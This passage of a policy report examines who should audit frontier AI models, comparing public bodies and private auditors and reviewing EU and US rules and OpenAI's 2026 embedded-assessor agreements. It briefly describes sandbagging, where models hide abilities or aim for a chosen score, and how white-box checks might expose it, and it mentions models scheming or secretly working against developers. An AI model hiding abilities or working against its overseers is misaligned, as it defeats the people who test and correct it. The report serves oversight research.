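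| Benchmarks | Low to moderate, but higher for dangerous subjects | Engineers with automated tools | Private auditor under public oversight |
| Adversarial tests | High for severe risks | A few experts in the danger and in machine learning | Public body or publicly appointed auditor |
| Systemic impact | Moderate to high: uncertain effects that appear slowly | Social scientists with usage data or study participants | Publicly appointed research group |

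#### Tests that need public involvement

Stein and colleagues recommend that a public body take a direct part in model tests that concern critical risks, require grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. One heading in their study reads "Gray- and Black-Box", but the text below it and the abstract refer to grey-box and white-box tests. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a version of the study revised in August 2025, makes the same recommendation.

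Few people see a model's internals, so outsiders would have trouble detecting a biased white-box test. The results are also sensitive, and a public body can give its staff security clearances. A public body's slowness matters less here because few companies can afford to train leading models, which leaves few developers to audit.

The condition about access misses some dangerous tests. Experts who question a model about nerve agents through an ordinary chat window need only black-box access, yet the model's answers may be just as dangerous as anything found in a white-box test. Stein and colleagues suggest in their abstract that private auditors could provide black-box tests in general, but in the main text they limit this to certain kinds, such as benchmarks. The narrower version is safer, because the danger of the subject should count for more than the type of access the auditor has.

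#### Audits that private firms can do

Stein and colleagues leave governance audits, most security audits and benchmarks to private auditors because the methods are more standardised and most of the information would not harm the public if it leaked. They also expect competition to improve benchmarks. The public body would accredit auditors, set quality standards and impose consequences on auditors who fail to meet them.

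For governance audits, this recommendation conflicts with the procedure's first step, which lets companies choose their auditors only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. A governance audit may use a standard risk-management checklist, but the risks of frontier AI are not well understood. A public body could resolve the conflict by appointing the private firm from the pool of auditors that Stein and colleagues suggest.

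According to *Outsider Oversight*, certificates for companies' environmental, social and governance practices risk becoming "cheap talk" because it is unclear what the auditors are checking. Governance audits of AI companies could easily have the same problem. Any competent lawyer can write a good safety policy, and a policy is weak evidence of what employees do. A public body should therefore give private auditors specific questions, such as whether the company delayed its last release when a test result crossed the limit in its policy.

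Security audits should be divided by how sensitive the information is. A private firm can check whether employees use strong passwords and whether the company repairs known flaws. But a foreign intelligence service could use a list of the remaining weak points around a model's weights to steal the model, so a public body or an appointed firm with security clearance is a better choice for that part of the audit.

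#### Audits of systemic impact

Audits of a model's effects on society may need anonymised usage data or data from trials with human participants. The company holds the usage data, but universities have many of the social scientists who can interpret it. Because a study can take months and is hard to repeat, readers have to trust the people who ran it. A publicly appointed university group would be independent enough and have the right skills. It would be slower to start, but this is less of a problem here because many effects on society only become visible after release.

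### A cyberattack test and a routine benchmark

Suppose the government wants to know whether a developer's new model could break into the computers that control a power grid.

The first step is to assess criticality. On the earlier scale of 1 to 3, a white-box test of this ability scores 2.75, higher than nuclear cybersecurity. The test therefore needs an independent auditor, which rules out the company's own staff and any auditor the company has chosen.

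The second step is to assess efficiency. There are few such models, so a public body could keep up with the number of tests. But the tests need grid engineers, penetration testers (specialists who break into systems with the owner's permission) and researchers who can examine a model's internals. They also need the model's weights and possibly classified information about real weaknesses in the grid. A government has the classified information, a security firm has the penetration testers, and the AI company has the weights, so none of them could do the whole job efficiently alone.

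In the third step, the government chooses the auditor whose strengths fit the audit. Independence and access matter most in this case, so a public body should lead the test, appoint a security firm with clearance and require the AI company to help.

The public body and the security firm would develop the test together, choosing the attacks and building a realistic copy of a grid's network. They would keep the details from the company so that it couldn't train the model on them. To collect evidence, the team would first run the model with hacking tools and without its usual safeguards.

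If the model did badly, the team would have to find out whether the low score was genuine. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that prompts or training can make models hide specific abilities or aim for a particular score, which is known as sandbagging. With white-box access, the team could run two checks that a tester who could only send questions could not. It could train a copy of the model on some hacking exercises to see whether its score jumped, and it could check whether the model's internal values differed between the test and ordinary work.

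The public body would judge the evidence, because deciding how much danger the grid can tolerate is a public matter. The security firm should be able to put any disagreement in writing, in case officials want a milder conclusion.

A routine benchmark is very different from the grid test. MMLU, for example, asks a model multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to history and law. A wrong score would do little direct harm, the procedure is standard, and the auditor needs only ordinary access. The company may want a new score after every update, so speed and price matter more. An auditor chosen by the company is good enough, provided a public body sometimes repeats the test.

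Even benchmarks are not yet fully standardised. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, covers automated tests with multiple-choice or open-ended questions, but not how evaluators should build their own tests. Private firms could therefore take over running a benchmark on a dangerous subject sooner than they could take over choosing its questions.

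The developer might therefore have to host officials in a secure room for the grid test and, in the same week, hire a commercial firm for the benchmark.

### Who should develop a new test

Thurnherr and colleagues consider only the first step of an audit, developing the test. They describe four ways to organise it. A public institute can develop the test itself, which is secure and independent but expensive and does little to help other evaluators grow. It can hire experts to work with its staff, which adds specialised knowledge but requires coordination. Public bodies, foundations or AI companies can give grants to third parties, who are freer to experiment but harder to supervise. Finally, the AI company can develop the test itself, which is cheap and draws on great expertise but creates a conflict of interest.

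The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between potential developers of a test, but its text lists eight. Four concern the risk:

- which expertise the subject requires, such as knowledge of viruses
- how sensitive the information is, and whether developers need security clearances
- how urgently governments need the test
- how strong an incentive the developers have to prevent the harm

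The others concern the method:

- how much access to the model the developers need
- how much the test costs to develop, including data and computing power
- which technical skills the method requires
- how easily others can verify that the test works, and how well its developers document it

Testing may require more access if the company plans to release the model's weights. Anyone could then retrain the model for harmful purposes, so the test has to account for retraining. Thurnherr and colleagues add that thieves could leak a closed model's weights, so it may be wise to test some closed models as if they were open.

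A government using the criteria would first identify who could develop the test. It would then look for the most suitable of these developers by asking who would be quickest or most efficient, and who is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. If a capable developer has a conflict of interest, the government would also ask whether, and how soon, a public body would notice if the test didn't work.

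Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to three examples. The first is a white-box test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. Developing this test requires extensive access to the model and possibly classified information, so they conclude that public bodies should do it in-house. The second is a study of whether a model helps people misuse biology with information that isn't classified, and the third is a black-box test for cyberattacks. For both, they suggest that public bodies fund several third parties and perhaps also oblige AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

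A company can reasonably develop a test for such serious risks, because a test is easier to inspect than a judgement. An outside expert can read the questions, try them on other models and see whether a more capable model scores higher. If the test is too easy to pass, the public body can reject it before anyone relies on the result.

This reasoning doesn't hold when developing a test can't be separated from running it. To draw out a hidden ability, testers often try one approach on a particular model, look at the answer and adjust. A company that develops such a test is therefore already collecting the evidence. Thurnherr and colleagues also note that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how others developed the test, so whoever judges the result needs good records of that work.

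If a government sorts organisations by capability first, it won't appoint an independent one that can't do the job, but it will favour the companies, which already have the models and the experts. It should therefore include organisations that could become capable in time, as Stein and colleagues do in their step on efficiency. Grants and free computing power could help some of them. The two works agree on much, but they don't independently confirm each other, because the later one adapts the earlier one's framework and Trager, Oueslati and Stein worked on both.

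### The case for a private auditing profession

Brundage and colleagues want a profession of supervised private auditors to do most of the auditing. They object only to relying entirely on governments, so their position allows testing by public bodies.

One of their arguments is that an auditor who works with several companies can spot shared weaknesses and pass on good practices. Lessons from the most advanced models could also help developers whose models reach the same abilities a year later. This is a good reason for the same auditors to examine several companies, but a public institute could do that too.

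Private auditors would have business even where no law requires an audit. A hospital or a bank that wants to use a model could rely on one credible audit instead of investigating the developer itself. Careful developers would also gain, because without audits a careless rival can make the same safety claims at lower cost. But customers mostly care about their own losses, and a bank has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a terrorist.

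Brundage and colleagues' best evidence for outside testing comes from public bodies, the British and American institutes. The institutes' results suggest that outsiders find faults the company has missed, but not that private outsiders would do it better. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell or provide audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These contributors know the work well, but they have an interest in a private market.

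The two sides are closer than their proposals suggest. Brundage and Stein both want supervised private auditors, and they disagree mostly about who should run the most dangerous tests and whether a government agency or a non-profit should supervise the auditors. Trager also contributed to the papers by Brundage, Stein and Thurnherr, although contributors to Brundage's paper do not necessarily endorse all of it.

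Thurnherr and colleagues give reasons for using both public and private evaluators. Private organisations have difficulty developing tests with classified material on a large scale, and in some areas of national security they can't use the most sensitive material at all, so the state has to run some tests itself. But if a public institute does all the audits and then loses its budget, nobody is left to do them. To avoid this single point of failure, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a variety of evaluators with different sources of funding.

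Public bodies should lead tests that need state secrets or carry the gravest risks, and private auditors should do most of the rest. A government could have a public institute and a private auditor examine the same model separately, then compare how many real faults each found and at what cost. If the private auditor did as well on several models, the government would have less reason to insist that officials do the testing.

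### Separating facts from judgement

Buck questions whether one organisation should do all the outside work. He distinguishes fact generation, such as running a test or trying to break into a network, from evidence analysis, which is deciding what the facts imply about the risk. He thinks the two probably require different skills, and criticises papers on AI auditing, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, for treating them as one activity.

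For example, an assessor might have to judge whether a thief could steal a model's weights. That depends on how well the company protects its network, which a penetration test may help show. The tester has to be good at breaking into computers, while the assessor has to weigh the test result against dozens of others and notice what is missing. Buck sees little benefit in having both work for the same organisation.

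He also suspects that during the period of greatest risk, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. This is plausible because companies already have the systems, usage records and engineers. Outside auditors are scarce, and they could examine more companies if they concentrated on judging the evidence instead of repeating thousands of routine measurements.

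The main objection is that a company can mislead an honest assessor without inventing anything. It could report a test in which its engineers made little effort to draw out a dangerous ability. The low score would be accurate but would wrongly suggest that the model is safe. In Gujarat, even simple pollution readings were often false when nobody checked them. Facts from a company are therefore useful for a critical audit only if outsiders can decide which facts they need, repeat a random sample of the tests and run the most important ones themselves.

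Readers face a similar problem with the assessor's own report, because some conclusions rest on private facts that the report leaves out. Buck calls this evidence laundering, though not as a criticism, and gives METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks as an example. He says an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims) didn't depend on undisclosed company information. An expert who disagrees with a review like that can go through its reasoning step by step. When a review relies on private facts, the expert has to take part of it on trust, so the assessor's independence matters more.

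Testers can have secrets too, such as the questions in a biological weapons test. A public body that withholds these questions also has to ask readers to trust it. Showing the questions to a second independent organisation with clearance would help.

### Mixed teams

For the most demanding model tests, Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team, which would combine the officials' legal authority, the appointed experts' rare skills and the company's knowledge of its own systems. Such a team also makes it easier for a public body to learn, so that it depends less on the company next time.

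As the Boeing 737 MAX case showed, formal authority alone does not make a team independent of the company it audits. In a well-designed team of officials, experts and company staff, the public body would therefore choose the questions, the model version and the date when testing ends. The experts would design the tests and interpret the results with the officials. Company staff would connect the software, explain how the system works and point out factual mistakes, but they would leave the room while the others discussed the conclusions. The team would also record every instruction from the company, so that a later reviewer could check whether any had influenced the work.

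OpenAI kept more control than this in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A public body with legal powers could have given the investigators from METR and Redwood a wider scope and more protection. It would have had to start quickly, because records and memories of an incident soon become less reliable.

Mixed teams take time to organise and would be excessive for ordinary audits. When an auditor mainly lacks one kind of expertise, it is simpler to subcontract a specialist, such as a virologist for two weeks, than to bring together three institutions.

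### What AI laboratories can credibly contribute

An AI company's contribution is most credible if someone else can check it or if it goes against the company's interests. The company can supply the model, complete test records and engineers who explain unexpected behaviour. It can also develop tests that outsiders verify, and report its own failures. It can't credibly give the final verdict on whether a critical risk is acceptable, especially if the evidence is secret.

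Companies could make their internal tests more credible by registering them in advance, which Thurnherr and colleagues suggest as a possible requirement. Before testing a model, a company would tell a public body which safety tests it planned to run. If the company later reported only eight of ten results, the body would know to ask about the other two. Registration would make bad results harder to hide, though a company could still plan weak tests.

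Stein and colleagues also recommend that companies specify in advance how they will respond to particular test results. A company might promise to delay a release if the model completes more than a certain share of simulated attacks. If it sets the limit after seeing the score, it can always choose one that the model passes. An independent auditor should still review the limit, because a company could set it too high from the start.

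Buck describes a dilemma for auditors when a company withholds evidence. If the auditor uses its best guess, a company with unusually poor security does better by staying silent. If the auditor assumes the worst, the rating may be wrong, and the company can easily dismiss it. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, initially gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. An auditor could avoid this by publishing its best estimate of the risk alongside a list of the evidence it asked for and didn't get.

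## What laws and company agreements require of auditors

Most outside audits of frontier AI in 2026 happened because a company had agreed to them. The EU has standards for outside evaluators, American legislators have written laws and bills about auditors, and six companies have jointly pledged to use outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made arrangements with particular evaluators. These rules and agreements differ in who selects and pays the auditor, which conflicts of interest they bar, what skills they require, who may publish the findings and who checks the auditor.

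### European rules for platforms and AI models

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. It doesn't cover AI models as such, but legislators could copy much of it.

For frontier AI, the EU relies on its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. NPR notes that the Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. But companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to use such evaluators for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

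| Question | DSA, Article 37 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The platform | The developer |
| Who pays? | The platform | No fixed rule, but the developer must provide adequate access, time and other resources |
| Which conflicts are barred? | Related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit, more than 10 consecutive years with one platform, and fees that depend on the result | Evaluators must be independent, but there are no time limits like those in the DSA |
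| What skills are necessary? | Proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence | Expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and good information security |
| Who publishes? | The platform, which may remove confidential details but must give regulators the full report | Evaluators keep control over their findings, subject to confidentiality |
| Who checks the auditor? | Regulators receive the reports, but no body licenses auditors | The developer explains its choice of evaluator to the AI Office |

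The DSA bans auditors from related consulting and from fees that depend on the result, which removes two reasons to be lenient. But it lets platforms choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's old system did with polluting plants. An auditor in its second year can earn eight more years of fees if the platform remains satisfied, so it still has a reason to be lenient.

The DSA is stronger on access. A platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer its questions and refrain from unduly influencing the audit. The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the platform has one month to report what it will change, and must justify any recommendation it rejects. Under the same rules, an auditor of an AI developer would depend less on the developer's goodwill, and the developer could not ignore the auditor's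 report without explanation.

The Code of Practice requires skills better suited to frontier AI than general expertise in risk management, since someone with that expertise may know nothing about pathogens. It also bars developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test questions.

The code makes two exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluators. A developer doesn't need one for a risk if the new model is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model it has already assessed. It may also go ahead without one if it searched early (the code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

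The exception for a failed search is understandable, because few people can do this work and a strict rule could stop a release when they were all busy. But it weakens the evaluators' bargaining position. If a developer offers too little time or access, the best evaluators may decline, and the developer may then cite their absence as its reason for using none. The AI Office could prevent this by asking what terms the developer offered. It could also keep its own list of qualified evaluators, so that the developer doesn't decide alone whether any exist.

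### State laws and bills in the United States

Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers starting in 2028. Setting a date mainly helps auditors build up their resources, because a firm that knows it will have customers every year can hire and train people in advance. But requiring regular audits doesn't make an auditor independent if the developer can replace it after a critical report. A yearly audit could also miss several new models unless the auditor returns after each major release.

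California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, focuses on who oversees auditors. The state's Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify developers, after considering the organisations' staff qualifications and independence from the industry, and could withdraw the designation. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its model.

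SB 813 would address both independence and competence before an organisation starts work. But developers could choose a lenient one from among the designated organisations. The Attorney General would have to notice and act on this, which requires technical staff that a prosecutor's office may not have.

AB 1405, a more modest bill also from California, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report enrolled auditors' misconduct, as introduced in 2025. An auditor's own employees would be best placed to report a dishonest audit. A public register would help customers find auditors and make it harder for a discredited one to start again under a new name. But auditors wouldn't be examined when they enrol, so one could register without the skill or computing power to test a frontier model.

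The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce it. Evaluators with a legal right to work inside AI companies would no longer need the companies' permission, but their independence would depend on who licenses and pays them, which is still undecided. If the company still chose and paid the evaluators, they would have a reason to be lenient even though their access was guaranteed.

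### The White House accord and Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent outsider assess their safety practices. According to NPR, the steps are voluntary and there is no uniform set of rules for evaluators. The accord makes an audit more likely, but without such rules each company can decide for itself what makes an evaluator independent and how much time and access to provide.

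Anthropic had already announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September. NPR describes it as the field's first embedded partnership with an outside evaluator, meaning Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. Accenture is very large and could probably send more people than any of the specialised non-profits, but it is less certain that enough of them would understand frontier models.

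Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. It therefore benefits if customers trust those tools, and an alarming safety report could hurt its sales. Neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

The DSA's ban on consulting might not prevent such an arrangement, because it covers only services related to the matters under audit. Anthropic could argue that selling a model to businesses is unrelated to testing its safety. A rule for frontier AI would have to cover all business between the auditor and the company.

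An opinion piece in Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control by the company. The writer, who invests in start-ups, gives no source for this. Even a sincere public statement protects an evaluator less than a contract, because a company can reinterpret the statement after an awkward finding.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

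On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published principles for outside evaluators' work, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. The principles are based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether staff followed its conditions.

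The principles include the competence and independence of assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. They also limit access to what is proportionate to the task and within legal, security and intellectual property limits. This is a considerable restriction, since an employee studying the same question would not normally have to show that access to each document was proportionate.

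On 16 November OpenAI announced the first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their agreements cover different subjects and have different limits.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
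| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes all four but points out that none of them will mainly check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The September principles had included part of this task, along with investigations of serious incidents, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The November agreements therefore consist mostly of model tests and cover little of what a governance audit would examine.

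#### Staff, time and computing power

These agreements give evaluators more time than they have usually had. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months, or 24 person-months. That is towards the lower end of the range that Stein and colleagues estimated for drawing out a model's hidden tendencies.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a short visit can limit an auditor's work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. With more people or more weeks, the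 team could have checked a larger share of the records itself.

Tests before a release are even more hurried. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model and received four, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 standard. NPR quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, as saying that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power for the short timelines and wants the law to set how extensive evaluations must be.

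OpenAI provides Apollo and Transluce with the computing power and tools for their tests, so both depend on OpenAI to extend a test. Apollo's staff also work on OpenAI's equipment. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its secrets on its own machines, but this arrangement gives an assessor less privacy while it forms its conclusions.

#### Payment and other ties

Coverage of the November agreements has focused on access, with little about fees. METR accepts free use of models but no payment. It has acknowledged that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

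Goodfire has a different potential conflict. The Information, as quoted by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its autonomy. But an assessor has a reason to stay attractive to an audited company that might buy it, and Goodfire's investors may be less willing to refuse a second offer.

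Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so thezvi compares it to contract work. Such help can make a model safer, perhaps more than a public report would. But it is closer to consulting than to auditing, so it deserves less weight than a finding from an evaluator who works for the public.

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors rightly cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. They go further than the White House accord, which leaves both subjects to the companies. However, OpenAI wrote the protocols and is also the company being assessed. In a licensing system, a separate body would decide whether an assessor's ties were acceptable.

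#### Which employees the assessors may talk to

Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. In its announcement, OpenAI promises that Transluce, too, will have contact with researchers, so her count may be too low or may refer to freer conversations.

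Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to be careful with the article's tone, but the terms it describes mostly come from the assessors' own announcements. A company needs some say over who gets access to its secrets, but it could reject someone for being too critical and give security as the reason. A right to appeal to someone outside the company would help.

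OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

### Who decides what the public reads

Apollo's agreement is the most informative about publication. Apollo plans two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

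Apollo calls the right to describe its working conditions "meta-transparency". This protection is valuable because it doesn't require the company to reveal trade secrets. If OpenAI withholds the records of one month of training, Apollo can say so, and readers can treat that month as unexamined. Without such a right, readers might assume from Apollo's silence that nothing was wrong.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and publish the finding if there was one. If Apollo couldn't access the records and OpenAI refused to confirm the story, Apollo could only say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

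This rule has a reasonable basis, since employees can be mistaken and a company should be able to correct rumours. But it gives OpenAI the most control over the claims that are hardest to check any other way. A better rule might let the assessor publish an unconfirmed statement alongside OpenAI's objection, provided the statement revealed nothing dangerous.

OpenAI's September principles also give companies time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often do the same, because attackers can use a published flaw until it is fixed. A delay protects the public only if it has a fixed limit, and it makes less sense for findings that nobody could exploit, such as a poorly designed test.

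The ban on removing findings merely because they are unfavourable depends on someone judging why a company wants a sentence removed. Almost any finding about an unreleased model includes some confidential detail, which the company could give as its reason. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents in the week the company announced the agreements. An assessor's published findings could help the state's case, so OpenAI may also become more cautious about what it lets assessors publish.

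An article in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than the evaluator or the company, decide what to leave out of the public version of an audit report. The report would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each removal and any serious disagreement. A public body with security clearance could do this review without running the whole audit. Under the DSA, regulators see the complete audit report, so it is risky for a platform to remove something from the public version only because it is embarrassing.

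Transluce's agreement with OpenAI leaves a larger gap. Although Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will give independent insights to the company and the public, by thezvi's account they can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be more capable than any on sale. The first six weeks are partly a test of whether Transluce and OpenAI can work together, since they intend to follow up with about eight weeks of work and broader access in early 2027.

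### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

In early October 2026, about six weeks before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising safety concerns.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that the company didn't say what he had done wrong, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

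Balesni, who was also involved in the investigation, wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Wang warned that other employees would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

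OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers had described in an open letter. The company said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private.

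Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company must be able to dismiss someone for giving away secrets, and sharing information with a safety organisation can still break a legitimate rule. The later agreement with METR shows that the complete break Balesni feared did not happen. But if OpenAI gave Korbak no details of what he had done, his former colleagues can't know what they are allowed to share.

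That uncertainty matters for audits even if OpenAI acted properly. Assessors often learn where to look from employees who mention a problem, and employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to say will probably say less. The list of approved contacts could help by making clear that the people on it may speak. It doesn't help employees who know about a fault but aren't on the list, so embedded audits also need a protected way for employees to contact assessors without going through their managers.

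After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that OpenAI wanted to walk back Altman's promise of employee-like access. He argued that embedded auditing only works if auditors get such access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce does not, and it also says its own pilot falls short of that standard.

### Apollo's complaint about access

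In early December 2026, during the pilot, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving its assessors the access it had promised. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), he complained that the company treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Apollo is supposed to judge whether models try to undermine their developers during training, in tests and in internal use, so evidence from one phase would leave much of that question unanswered.

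Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

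Both descriptions could be accurate, since the largest training run may contain an enormous amount of evidence and still be one part of one model's training. Nightingale's researchers thought the access was insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be honest, but the audit would have used most of the 24 person-months without telling the public whether the models are safe.

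Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, had already warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. A team of six people working for four months is substantial, but it can't use its time well while it is still negotiating access.

The dispute also gives some evidence of Apollo's independence. An organisation that only wanted to please OpenAI would be unlikely to criticise it publicly during a pilot, with future work at stake. Apollo's right to discuss its conditions probably made this easier. But Apollo has no authority to demand the records it says it needs, and OpenAI alone decides whether to widen the scope. Under a law with access rights like those in Article 37, Apollo could have taken the complaint to a regulator instead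 of posting it on social media.
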